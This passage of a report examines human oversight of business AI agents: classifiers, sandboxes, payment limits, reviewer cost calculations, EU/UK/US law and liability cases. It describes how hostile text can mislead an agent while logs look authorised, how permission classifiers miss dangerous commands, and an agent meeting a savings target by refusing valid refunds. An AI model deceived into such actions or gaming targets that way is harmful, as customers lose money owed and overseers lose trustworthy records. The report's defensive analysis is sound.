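Anthropic's results don't show how large the problem of shared blind spots is. The classifier missed a larger share of the actions that Anthropic's agents had really attempted than of the artificial leaks. Shared blind spots would produce that gap, but so might the different kinds of action in the two sets. A retailer might reduce the problem by using a classifier from a different company, although models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

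### Willison's objection

Willison prefers auto mode to constant approval prompts, but he points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He wants more independent evidence that auto mode stops hostile instructions, and he doubts that any version could catch every case in which harmful software looks like a normal part of the task. He would therefore rather deny agents access to anything that could do harm.

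Taken literally, this would rule out the refund agent, because any tool that pays refunds can pay the wrong ones. But the retailer can set the payment system to allow only refunds of an order's price to the card that paid for it.

### Limits outside the model

With that limit, the payment to the new bank account fails. Code compares the requested destination with the card on the order and rejects the request if they differ. It does this whether the agent made a mistake or a fraudster deceived it, and even if the classifier also failed to detect the fraud. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes training, instructions and classifiers, which affect what an agent tends to do, from limits on its surroundings, which determine what it can do. For example, an agent that never receives a password can't leak it.

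Firm limits on what an agent can do can also reduce the number of approvals. Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent change files in its workspace but blocks network access by default. Because the agent could do less damage, Claude Code no longer had to ask for approval of many actions, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

Limits don't stop bad payments that fall within them. If the agent tries again and refunds $90 to the original card, the destination and amount are right and the order has had no earlier refund. Code can't tell from those facts that the customer is lying. The retailer can only cap the loss, for example by letting the agent pay out no more than $5,000 a day without an employee's approval. On a day when many customers return a faulty product, an employee would have to raise that cap.

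An agent may also be able to get around a limit by using another tool. A rule that refunds must go to the original card offers little protection if the agent can also change the card on an order. Anthropic advises treating approval of a destination as permission for everything the agent can do there. It also found that its own protective software was less dependable than established tools. A retailer should therefore use its payment provider's controls where they exist, such as a ban on refunding more than the customer paid.

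TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at a network equipment vendor, recommends giving each agent limited permissions that expire and that staff can withdraw. For example, the refund agent's access to payments could end each evening unless an employee renewed it.

### A delay before the money leaves

The retailer's software could accept the $90 refund immediately but send the money the next morning. Until then, an employee can cancel it without having to recover the money. A delay also lets the retailer use information that didn't exist when the agent decided. If someone at the same address reports another missing parcel that evening under a different name, software can extend the hold and alert an employee.

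A delay is useful only if a person or an automated check looks for problems before it ends. Holding payments overnight wouldn't help with a fault that takes the retailer a month to notice. A delay also makes honest customers wait, so the retailer might hold only claims with a warning sign, such as a recorded delivery. The reply to the customer should describe the refund as pending, because the retailer can cancel an unsent payment more easily than it can take back a promise.

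Companies can make other actions reversible in a similar way. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a setting that lets it change files in a folder but not delete them. A retailer could likewise let its agent mark an order as closed but not erase the record.

### Inspecting closed cases

An employee who inspects a sample of closed cases has information that nobody had when the case was decided, such as a later complaint or bank dispute. She can also find wrong refusals, which the payment checks can't catch.

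Inspection comes too late to stop the payment, and a rare fault may not appear in the sample. The record can also make a bad decision look normal. Anthropic notes that after hostile text has misled an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. TechRadar's article adds that a record of what an agent did reveals almost nothing about why the agent did it.

The retailer should therefore save what the agent read, the rules in force and the result of each check, as well as the payment. In the grinder case, this would show that the agent had received the courier's record and paid anyway. The inspector probably can't recover the $90, but she can have the payment tool hold every later claim that contradicts a delivery record until an employee reviews it.

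## What does the law require, and who answers for a mistake?

A retailer might choose the checks described so far for its own protection. The law may also require them, depending mostly on whom the agent's decision affects and how seriously, so two agents built from the same software can fall under very different rules. For example, the retailer might also run an agent that reads applications for warehouse jobs, ranks them and sends a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. Several of the laws that cover this second agent changed during 2026, and some of the strictest duties don't apply yet.

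### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of one, that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes credit scoring, grading students and filtering job applications, but not retail refunds.

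The refund agent could still be covered by the list if the retailer lets it decide who may pay in instalments, because it would then probably be judging creditworthiness. An AI system that scored the refund reviewers on how many planted errors they caught might also be covered, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of traits such as a person's reliability or performance at work. The European Commission's *Employment* page applies these rules to hiring. Software that schedules interviews or confirms a professional licence is exempt. Software that ranks CVs is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. A background-check tool is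 also high-risk if its warnings heavily influence who advances, even when a person formally reviews each file. The retailer's applicant agent therefore stays high-risk even if an employee has to click "reject".

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reads the Commission's position the same way. But the guidelines are not final. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), and still called them drafts in September. Courts could disagree with some of the examples.

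The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A retailer that buys a recruitment tool is a deployer. If the retailer instead uses a general office assistant to sift applicants, Article 25 can make the retailer the provider, which has many more duties. The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU if the system's output is used there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

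Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, Article 6 doesn't apply until those dates either. Article 86 will let people ask for an explanation of certain decisions about them, but until Article 6 applies, it has no high-risk systems to cover.

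Some duties already apply to both agents. Since 2 August 2026, the law has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This includes customers who write to the refund agent. Companies must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendments softened this duty from the original Act, which required companies to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

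### What the overseer and the company must do

Article 14 is about how the provider builds the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July amendments, lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
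- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

For the applicant agent, this means a recruiter should be able to see why an application ranked low, put a rejected applicant back on the list, and stop the rejections if, say, everyone with a foreign diploma falls below the cut-off.

Nothing in the list requires a recruiter to approve each rejection. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop might be enough under this article. The article requires human approval for only one narrow use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before a company acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control.

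The item on automation bias is the weakest. A provider could plausibly meet it with a warning in the manual, and the evidence on reviewers suggests that a warning won't do much. The article's first paragraph is harder to meet because it requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", though nobody knows yet how a regulator will measure that.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the retailer, as deployer, will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system helps make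 decisions about them. A large company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

"Authority" is fairly easy to test. A recruiter who needs her manager's permission to overturn a rejection but not to confirm one doesn't have enough authority. "Support" should include time, though the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

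### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, so the applicant agent is regulated despite the postponement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

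A refused $40 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, although one could argue that it affects the customer's legal rights. The case for applying it is stronger if the agent refuses a $2,000 refund or bans a customer for suspected fraud. Rejecting a job applicant is a much clearer case, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. EU data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but a retailer with 60 applicants would struggle to argue the same.

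On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for suppliers of scores to argue that they only advise and that their customers decide. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it hadn't calculated it.

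The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks applicants for hundreds of employers or sells retailers a fraud score for each customer. It is unsettled how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The outcome is much less certain for an employer that follows a ranking 70% of the time.

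In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A company that wants to rely on this change should first check that it has become law.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed companies to automate significant decisions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. The retailer could let its agent reject British applicants without first finding an exception, if it offers these safeguards. It should be careful with CVs, since many mention an illness or a union post.

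In the EU, the employer needs a justification before it automates the decision. Britain instead relies on the rejected applicant to object afterwards, and many people who receive a polite rejection won't do so.

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and companies that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These are decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, so the rules cover hiring but not ordinary refunds. Job applicants will get a notice beforehand, a right to information about how the technology was used, and a right to opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works as intended and doesn't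 discriminate unlawfully.

On 30 September 2026, California also enacted a law against leaving firing decisions to AI alone. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025. Because the law is about firing, it doesn't help the warehouse applicants, but it matters to the retailer's refund reviewers if software scores their work.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026. In spring 2026 the state was working on a narrower replacement. Many published summaries describe the 2024 text, so an employer there should rely on the current statute.

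| Law | Refund agent | Agent that rejects applicants |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk; customers must know they are dealing with AI | High-risk; main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually not covered; possibly for large sums or bans | Covered unless a person has a real part in the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually not a significant decision | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data |
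| California's rules | Not a significant decision | Covered from 1 January 2027 |

The refund agent is subject to only light requirements in all four rows, but ordinary consumer law still applies to it. A customer with a legal right to her money back for a cracked kettle keeps that right even if the agent refuses the refund.

### When an approval counts

Article 22 and the British and Californian rules all depend on whether a person was really involved. The British statute's standard is "meaningful human involvement", and it requires companies to consider how much the decision relied on profiling. European data protection authorities have said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

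California's test is the most concrete. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these requirements is not met, the decision counts as having no human involvement, even if the company's documented process includes a human reviewer.

Suppose the applicant agent proposes 900 rejections, and a recruiter confirms them all in three hours, an average of 12 seconds each. She may be well trained and free to disagree, but she can hardly have read the applications, so her approval would probably fail California's second condition. It would also be weak evidence of human involvement in Europe. A recruiter who also confirmed all 900 rejections, but read every application first, would be in a much better position.

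Courts have examined whether such approvals involved real review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic. An employer that expects to rely on human review should therefore record what reviewers saw, how long they spent and how often they changed the outcome.

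### Who pays when an agent is wrong?

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had given no reason why a customer should trust one page over another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

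The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But if a company answers for what its software tells a customer, it presumably also answers for a payment its software refuses. If the refund agent promises 30 days when the policy allows 14, the retailer will probably have to honour the promise, at least where the customer relied on it.

A later American case concerns whether the supplier is liable too. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley's discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, meaning a party that acts for another, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to it.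 In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants as well. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they suggest that when a company buys such a tool, both it and the supplier may face legal claims.

New EU rules on defective products won't change much for either of the retailer's agents. The rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused refund or a missed job. The EU also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. For most business agents, who pays therefore still depends on contract, consumer and discrimination law, and on any limits in the supplier's terms.

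### The moral crumple zone

Companies usually pay the compensation for a mistake, but an individual often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to how the system had confused them or left them badly prepared to take over.

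In 2018, an Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash in Arizona while driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the employee, Rafaela Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had designed the system, switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while it drove itself, and given one person the tedious job of watching it.

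The case also shows the limits of Elish's idea. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and most people would say she bore some of the blame. A reviewer who knowingly approves a fraudulent refund for a friend is also responsible. Blame is harder to assign when the company gave someone formal responsibility without the time or information to exercise it.

The AI Act places its duties on companies, which gives employees some protection, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter who clicked "reject". A fair internal rule would require the employer to check first what the prompt showed her and how many other cases she had to clear that hour. If a careful colleague would have made the same decision from the same screen, the fault lies with whoever designed the review.

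### Should the law require approval?

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It expected such rules to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and wanted them to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. The evidence on reviewers mostly supports this. A law that required more approvals would also leave more people to take the blame for mistakes they had little power to prevent, because the log records who approved each action.

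Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but the bigger weakness in its argument is that its evidence comes mostly from programmers watching an agent do their own work. They notice when it goes wrong, and they want it to go right. A rejected warehouse applicant has nobody watching on her behalf, and the employer may have 50 other people to choose from, so it loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting her. When the people harmed by a mistake don't choose the safeguards, a company left to its own judgement is likely to provide too little oversight.

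Flexible standards are also hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether somebody signed off on a rejection, although a signature is easy to fake. But experts could argue at length over whether that person was "in a position to intervene."

The two sides are closer than they sound, because an action is different from a decision. The applicant agent might make 40 tool calls on one application, and none of the laws discussed here would require a person to approve them all. Where these laws call for human involvement in hiring, they call for it in the rejection, the one decision that matters to the applicant. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, users of its products can require approval for chosen actions, such as sending an invitation, and let the agent read their calendar freely. Safin and Balta describe legal requirements as similar hard limits that reserve certain decisions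 for people. They think an agent that can only read and report could run almost entirely on its own, even under strict rules.

A good law would probably require a company both to have a reviewer and to show that the review works, as Green proposes for government agencies. None of these laws explicitly requires a company to measure how many of an agent's mistakes its reviewers catch. Testing reviewers with planted errors would be harder in hiring than in refunds, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The retailer could therefore plant only obviously unfair rejections.

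## Which decisions should stay with people?

The law reserves few business decisions for people, so a company has to decide for itself about most of them. It can start by comparing the cost of human review with the savings. This works quite well for refunds, but it leaves out much of what the company owes the people it decides about.

### Four kinds of decision

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) offers executives an AI Decision Matrix for sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer is from the data. Risk is how much damage a wrong decision would do, and high-risk decisions are often harder to reverse.

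The researchers from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) and the University of Münster also split each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the limits and what counts as success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the decision. Learning means watching the results, answering for them and improving the process.

| Type of decision | Framing | Acting | Learning |
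|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (low ambiguity, low risk) | The company sets the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential (low ambiguity, high risk) | Leaders set the limits and the risk they accept | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system |
| Exploratory (high ambiguity, low risk) | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams who use the AI |
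| Strategic (high ambiguity, high risk) | Senior executives | People, with support from AI | Senior executives |

For the retailer, refunding one cracked kettle is routine. Refunding everyone who bought a recalled kettle is consequential because, although the rule is clear, a mistake could affect thousands of customers. Trying out new wording for the agent's replies is exploratory, as long as staff read it before customers do. Deciding how generous the refund policy should be is strategic, and the answer can't be worked out from records of past refunds.

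The researchers' main example is One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecoms company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. One routine agent turns a marketer's request for a group of customers into a database query, which has cut the time this takes by 60%. Marketing staff still check each group before a campaign starts. In customer service, which counts as consequential, agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in the company's app.

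One NZ's leaders decided the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use this rule to choose which customer interactions need a person in the loop. The company also tries new agents on small groups of customers first. But a small trial can't prove that a model will never misstate a price. Ordinary code that copies the price from a database into the reply would be a better safeguard.

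The strategic example is One NZ's network. Fifteen agents analyse its data, other agents combine their results, and a supervising agent recommends how to manage power. People make the decision because it involves a trade-off between reliability, cost and customers' experience. Yet One NZ has gradually introduced closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own readings without waiting for a person. The two practices are consistent if people decide how much reliability to give up for a lower cost, and agents make the small adjustments that follow. In that case, "managing the network" is several decisions that belong in different parts of the matrix, and a company would have to separate them before it could sort them.

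A decision can also move from one type to another, and the risk can rise even if the agents perform no worse than before. One NZ's marketing staff first used agents to write campaign content, which was exploratory because people could correct it before anyone else saw it. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, and Sebastian and colleagues treat this as a move into the strategic type.

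Sebastian and colleagues based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. They didn't interview the employees who review agents' work or the customers affected by it, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. They also don't compare results between companies that divide decisions this way and companies that don't. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, a description of its current research, acknowledges that evidence on how to divide decisions between agents and people is limited. The matrix is therefore more useful for organising a discussion than for proving what works.

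The risk-based approach also leaves each company to decide for itself where low risk ends and high risk begins. The researchers describe high risk as financial, operational or reputational damage, which seems to mean mostly damage to the company. Wrongly rejecting one warehouse applicant does the employer almost no harm, so a manager could easily classify that decision as low risk.

### When is a review worth its cost?

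For decisions about money, a short calculation can help with the first gap. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. Without review, the average loss per case is *p* × *L*. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the average loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but each case now costs *c* to review. Review therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

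Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, and checking each refund takes an employee three minutes, which costs the retailer $3. If she catches 60% of the errors, review saves more than it costs, on average, only for refunds above $250. If she catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $1,100. These thresholds are illustrations, not recommended limits. The 60% is invented, and the 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands, not wrong refunds, that Anthropic's paid testers refused. The calculation also assumes that the retailer loses the full amount of every wrong refund.

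The threshold falls quickly if the retailer can pick out suspicious claims, such as those that contradict a delivery record.

| Share of these refunds that are wrong | Threshold if reviewers catch 13.6% | Threshold if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,100 | $250 |
| 10% | $220 | $50 |
| 20% | $110 | $25 |

So a single dollar limit for all refunds is wasteful. The retailer would do better to review a suspicious $60 claim than an ordinary $200 one.

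A good automated check makes routine human review less worthwhile. Suppose a permission classifier checks each refund first, and that it and the reviewers do as well on refunds as they did on commands in Anthropic's study. The reviewers would then catch only about 0.6% of the original errors in addition to those the classifier blocks, and reviewing a refund would be worth the cost only if the refund were above about $26,000. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from six commands that the testers refused and the classifier allowed.

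The same calculation shows whether a slower review is worth it. If the employee spends 20 minutes instead of three, the cost rises from $3 to $20, and she might catch 80% of errors instead of 60%. Those 20 percentage points justify the extra $17 only for refunds above $4,250. For most refunds, the retailer gains more by choosing the right ones to review than by spending longer on each review.

Review has other costs too. It delays the customer's money, and the reviewer will sometimes refuse a refund that the agent was right to pay. If *w* is the cost of the delay, *f* the share of good refunds that she wrongly refuses, and *G* the loss from each such refusal, review pays when

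*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

If the delay costs 50 cents per case and the reviewer refuses 1% of good refunds, losing $100 of business each time, the $250 threshold rises to about $370 and the $1,100 threshold to about $1,650.

The cost of a wrong refusal is harder to estimate. When the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund for a kettle, the retailer keeps the money but may lose some future business, and the customer bears the rest of the loss. A retailer that counts only its own money might conclude that it should never check refusals. Even if it counts the customer's $40 as a loss, reviewing every refusal at $3 each would cost more than it saves when only 2% are wrong. But if customers can contest refusals, those who know they are right are more likely to do so. If 30% of contested refusals are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, each $3 review saves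 $7.20 on average.

The calculation also treats each case separately, although many small errors may have one cause. For example, an agent that takes "left with a neighbour" as proof of delivery might wrongly refuse 30 customers a day, costing them $1,200 if each claim is for $40. No single claim would justify a review, but staff could check a random 50 of the day's 1,000 closed cases for $150. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, they have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of these refusals on any given day and a 93% chance within three days. The checks would be well worth the money if whoever finds one wrong refusal looks for others like it. Similarly, a $95 fraud is far below either threshold, but 500 linked frauds cost $47,500, so the retailer should apply the calculation to the whole group.

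### Giving an agent more autonomy in stages

All of these calculations need an error rate, which a retailer with a new agent doesn't have. It can measure one by giving the agent autonomy in stages:

1. The agent recommends a decision on each refund, and an employee makes it.
2. The agent pays refunds up to $50 for a small group of customers, and staff check every case afterwards.
3. The agent pays refunds up to $100 for all customers, and staff check a random sample.
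4. The retailer raises the limit or adds new kinds of claim, one at a time.

If errors increase, the agent goes back a stage.

It makes sense to start with decisions that are easy to undo. The consultancy Deloitte recommends Amazon's distinction between reversible decisions, or two-way doors, and irreversible ones, or one-way doors. A company can make reversible decisions quickly but should take more care with irreversible ones. A refund that staff can still cancel the next morning is reversible, so it is a good candidate for the second stage.

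The retailer then needs to decide how much evidence is enough to give the agent more autonomy. If staff check about 300 independent cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because an agent that got 1% wrong would handle 300 cases without an error only 4.9% of the time. If they find one error, they need about 475 cases to support the same conclusion, and if they find two, about 630.

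This test is strict, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, which may be good enough, would get through 300 cases without a mistake only 22% of the time. It would be fairer to choose a larger sample in advance and allow a few errors. If the retailer instead repeated the test until the agent passed, a worse agent could eventually pass by luck.

The result also depends on how well the staff catch the agent's errors, so they should decide each case before they see its answer. If they instead just read the agent's file and catch 60% of its errors, finding none in 300 cases shows only that its error rate is below about 1.7%. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit is about 7%.

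Even a perfect check of 300 cases will probably miss a rare disaster. Suppose one case in 50,000 leads the agent to make a $100,000 mistake, such as sending the retailer's customer list to a stranger. That averages $2 per case, more than the 80 cents from ordinary errors if 2% of $40 refunds are wrong. But a check of 300 cases has only about a 0.6% chance of including such a mistake, and the retailer would have to check about 150,000 to have a 95% chance. At 1,000 cases a day, that would take 150 days, so the retailer would probably learn about the problem from the disaster itself. Technical limits, such as denying the agent access to the customer list, are better protection against such mistakes.

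Fraud is also difficult to test for, because fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that only makes recommendations. They have much more reason once it can pay them. The agent may therefore be less safe in the third stage than a clean record from the first suggests.

A company needs a new test whenever it changes the model or the procedure, because the old result applies only to the combination the company tested. A newer model could make fewer mistakes overall but also make one that the old model never made. The retailer can keep the cost down by reusing closed cases from earlier tests, as long as it keeps adding recent ones. It should also find out whether its provider can replace the model without notice.

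### Does a good record justify more autonomy?

The staged approach follows a common principle that an agent should earn its autonomy. People decide at set points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is, and the company relaxes the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil give more weight to the consequences of a mistake and to what the company is prepared to take responsibility for.

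Their two systems show how the approaches can differ. The company could let the system that repairs drilling-sensor data either recommend repairs or carry them out under supervision. As staff gain confidence, or as the company gets better at undoing bad repairs, it could move between these two levels without reassessing what the system can do. Staff can compare the repaired data with an independent record, so a good track record is evidence that the system repairs data well.

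The system that advises engineers on oil-field equipment is different because nobody can fully check its answers against an outside record, and interpreting them often takes an engineer's judgement. Engineers might accept 10,000 of its recommendations without noticing that some were wrong. Zheng and colleagues would give it more autonomy only on narrow, reversible tasks, as the automatic checks on those tasks improve.

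The two principles are compatible, and a company needs both. A good record shows that an agent is unlikely to make a mistake, but not how much harm a mistake would do. If the refund agent has handled 10,000 kettle refunds well, the retailer has good reason to let it handle toaster refunds, but not to let it ban customers for fraud.

Even a reversible action can do lasting harm if nobody notices the mistake. Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible but warn that a bad one can corrupt other data without anyone realising. A company should therefore ask how soon it would notice an error, as well as whether it could undo it.

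### Do some decisions belong to people however accurate the system is?

Suppose an employer has 1,000 suitable applicants for its warehouse jobs and enough places for all of them. Its AI agent would wrongly reject 3% of them, while its recruiters would wrongly reject 8%. Should the recruiters still decide?

One view is that people should make the decisions that matter to others' lives, because those affected are owed more than a decision that is likely to be right. They are also owed reasons they can dispute, an appeal to someone who can change the result, and a person who takes responsibility for it. An applicant who learns only that she scored 41 out of 100 can't point out that the agent mistakenly treated the two years she spent caring for her father as time spent doing nothing.

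The reply is that applicants are owed accuracy too. The agent would wrongly reject 30 applicants, compared with 80 for the recruiters. Keeping the recruiters in charge would mean 50 more people miss out on a job because of a principle meant to protect applicants. Recruiters don't always give reasons or hear appeals, and an employer can offer both after an automated decision.

The reply is fairly convincing about giving applicants reasons. The employer could tell each applicant which requirements she didn't meet and which facts the agent relied on. It shouldn't just pass on the model's own explanation, which may not describe what led to the score. But recruiters may not know exactly why they preferred one candidate either, so having a person decide doesn't guarantee an accurate reason.

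It is also fairly convincing about appeals, if they are easy to use. Even if only one in ten wrongly rejected applicants appealed, and all succeeded, the agent would have 27 wrong rejections left, far fewer than 80. However, confident people with time to spare are probably more likely to appeal, so the employer should also have recruiters check some rejections that nobody contests.

Public opinion seems to support appeals more clearly than it supports human decisions. One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026), a survey of 1,001 New Zealanders, found that 68% would be more comfortable with AI in customer service if they had a clear option to talk to a person. A third of those who had used AI services in the past year said the service had made it difficult to reach a person when they needed one. Comfort also depended on the stakes, with 43% comfortable with AI in retail but only 29% in finance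 and 27% in healthcare. One NZ's AI chief, Summer Collins, says that people want stronger guardrails, not less AI. One NZ runs dozens of agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the figures are consistent with it. The survey also measured only what makes people comfortable, which may differ from what treats them fairly.

Responsibility is more difficult. At One NZ, no agent goes into use without a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer, for example, was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts. This gives people someone to hold responsible, but the owner may never have looked at a particular applicant's case. Deloitte also cites research finding that people feel less ownership of decisions made by AI and are more likely to be dishonest when they delegate to it. A manager who would never lie to a customer might still give a refund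 agent a savings target that it can meet only by refusing valid claims. The owner should therefore have to answer for the agent's targets as well as its errors.

An average error rate also doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. The 30 applicants whom the agent wrongly rejects might all have foreign diplomas, while the recruiters' 80 mistakes might be spread more evenly. If many employers buy the same system, it may reject the same people at each of them, whereas a different recruiter might give them a chance. To show that the agent treats applicants better, the employer therefore has to check which applicants it gets wrong as well as how many.

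The argument from accuracy fails when there is no correct answer to compare the decision with. A customer might return an unwanted kettle two days late because she was in hospital. The agent can correctly report that the 14-day period has ended, but whether to make an exception depends on how the retailer wants to treat customers. Setting the refund policy involves the same kind of choice, as does deciding how to weigh a job applicant's experience against their potential. These are good decisions to reserve for people, because somebody has to choose the goal before anyone can measure how accurately an agent pursues it, and the people affected can reasonably expect that person to defend the choice.

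Hiring is harder because the case for letting an agent decide depends on error rates that employers can rarely measure. The 3% and 8% used here are invented. A retailer can find out whether its agent decides refunds better than its staff do, and if it does, the agent should probably decide most of them, with an easy appeal to a person. If an employer can't show that its agent judges applicants better than its staff do, it has no good answer to a rejected applicant who asks why no person considered her.
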